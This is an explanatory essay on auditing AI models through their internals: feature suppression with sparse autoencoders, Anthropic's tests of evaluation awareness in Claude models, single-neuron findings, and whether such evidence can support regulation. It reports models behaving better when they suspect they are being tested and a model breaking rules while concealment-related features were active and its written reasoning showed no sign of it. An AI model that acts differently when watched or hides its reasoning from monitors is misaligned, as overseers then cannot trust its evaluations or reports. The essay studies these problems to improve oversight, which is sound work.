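Gao and colleagues estimated that these clearer, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. A sparse model that matched one trained for $1 million would cost at least $100 million to train, and more to run. Companies will not build frontier models this way at that price, though cheaper methods may emerge.

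### Changing a model's internals

Auditors have to find readable parts in models that nobody designed to be read. As a model processes text, it produces huge numbers of internal values called activations. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break these down into patterns called features. They name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If a feature is active mainly in passages about fraud, they might label it "fraud".

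Such a label is based on correlation. A fraud feature might be active whenever a model refuses to help with a scam, yet not cause the refusal. To test whether it does, researchers predict what will happen if they suppress the feature, then suppress it and run the model again. They also suppress some unrelated features by a similar amount, because any large disturbance could change the model's behaviour.

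Anthropic used this method before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model had behaved unusually well in safety tests, but in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated auditor it had remarked that it might be in a test. Anthropic needed to know whether the good behaviour depended on that suspicion. It compared the model's features early and late in training and found that several of the features that had strengthened most were related to fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed features of this kind, the model remarked less often that it might be in a test, and in some tests it misbehaved more than it did when they suppressed random features.

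This is much better evidence than the transcripts alone that awareness of being tested was partly responsible for the good results. Anthropic reported that the increase in misbehaviour was modest and left it at or below the level of its earlier models. However, a feature for suspicious content may also help a model recognise a real scam, so suppressing it could do more than make a test seem real. Anthropic also designed, ran and reported the experiment itself.

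Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on the model's internals. *Section 4a*, a summary of that card, reports that features related to rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. Internal evidence can therefore expose problems that someone reading only the written reasoning would miss.

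Anthropic now uses such readings on a larger scale. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an AI investigator examined the model's internals during simulated tasks, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of being tested was connected to a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts passed the threshold for such a connection, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The essay criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

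That criticism matters because a judge who sees a connection in the readings has not tested it. The 43% figure shows the problem is common, but a reader can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 would have behaved better, worse or the same if it had believed the tasks were real. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested and repeating the tests, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5, would give at least a rough answer.

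### Single neurons

Two findings from late 2026 challenge the belief that led researchers to sparse autoencoders, that a model's individual neurons are mostly unreadable. The standard view was that each neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, because a network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. He counted a neuron's positive and negative values separately, so a single neuron can have one job for each. Anthropic researchers independently found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

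If this holds for frontier models, it would make audits easier to repeat. Neurons are part of the model, so two auditors who suppress the same neuron are running the same experiment. An autoencoder is itself a trained network, and two teams that train their own may end up with different features. It also misses some of the model's activity.

Understanding individual neurons is not enough to understand a model. If 10% of the neurons in a 500,000-neuron model had no single clear function, that would still be 50,000 neurons. Even if every neuron had a clear function, a decision could depend on thousands of them acting together.

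### Is this evidence ready to support regulation?

Davies and Bearman recommend that developers regularly report how well their models' reasoning can be monitored, in the system cards and safety evaluations they already publish. They propose that developers let qualified outsiders read the raw chain of thought and check relevant details of the model's architecture. Developers would also publish scores for legibility and faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour their monitoring misses, and how much monitoring improves when it covers the reasoning rather than actions alone. Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that no developer reports every item, but each item has been reported by at least one of them. They argue that without regular figures, reasoning could become less informative so gradually that outsiders would not notice until monitoring failed.

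The case for internal evidence has also grown stronger as models have become better at recognising tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that this ability could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. Unlike a higher score on the same test, an experiment on a model's internals can show whether a good result depends on the model recognising the test.

Critics reply that a regulator needs a measurement that means the same thing at every company, and none exists yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a strong advocate of this research, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that it was too early to make companies examine their models' internals, because it was unclear what a law should require. He favoured making them disclose how they use the methods they have. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, warned in *Interpretability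 Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers who find nothing wrong cannot be sure they looked in the right place. The findings on neurons may help with Amodei's objection by leading to more standard methods, but they do little to address Nanda's.

Developers could also game a legal pass mark. If they had to reach 80% on a particular hint test, they could train models to mention hints without making the rest of their reasoning more faithful. Davies and Bearman let developers choose their own tests partly to limit such gaming, but this makes results from different companies hard to compare and lets a developer choose a test on which its model does well.

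Another obstacle is that developers usually withhold the raw chain of thought, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models and partly because it sometimes contains dangerous information. When Apollo Research tested Astra before its release, for example, it could not compare the model's awareness of being tested with that of GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. It had to use the older GPT-5.5 instead.

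Disclosure has had limited influence on decisions so far. OpenAI reported that Astra had become harder to monitor and drew considerable criticism, but released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that concern for reputation may not be enough to keep reasoning readable.

Evidence from a model's reasoning and internals is good enough to justify disclosure duties and give investigators leads, but not to certify that a model is safe. Regulators can already use the simplest intervention, changing an input, even if the model's stated reasoning is unfaithful and its internals can't be interpreted. Suppose a bank's model gives a short credit history as the reason for rejecting an applicant. An inspector with access to the model can lengthen the history, change nothing else, and rerun the application many times. If the rejection rate stays the same, the explanation was probably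 wrong.
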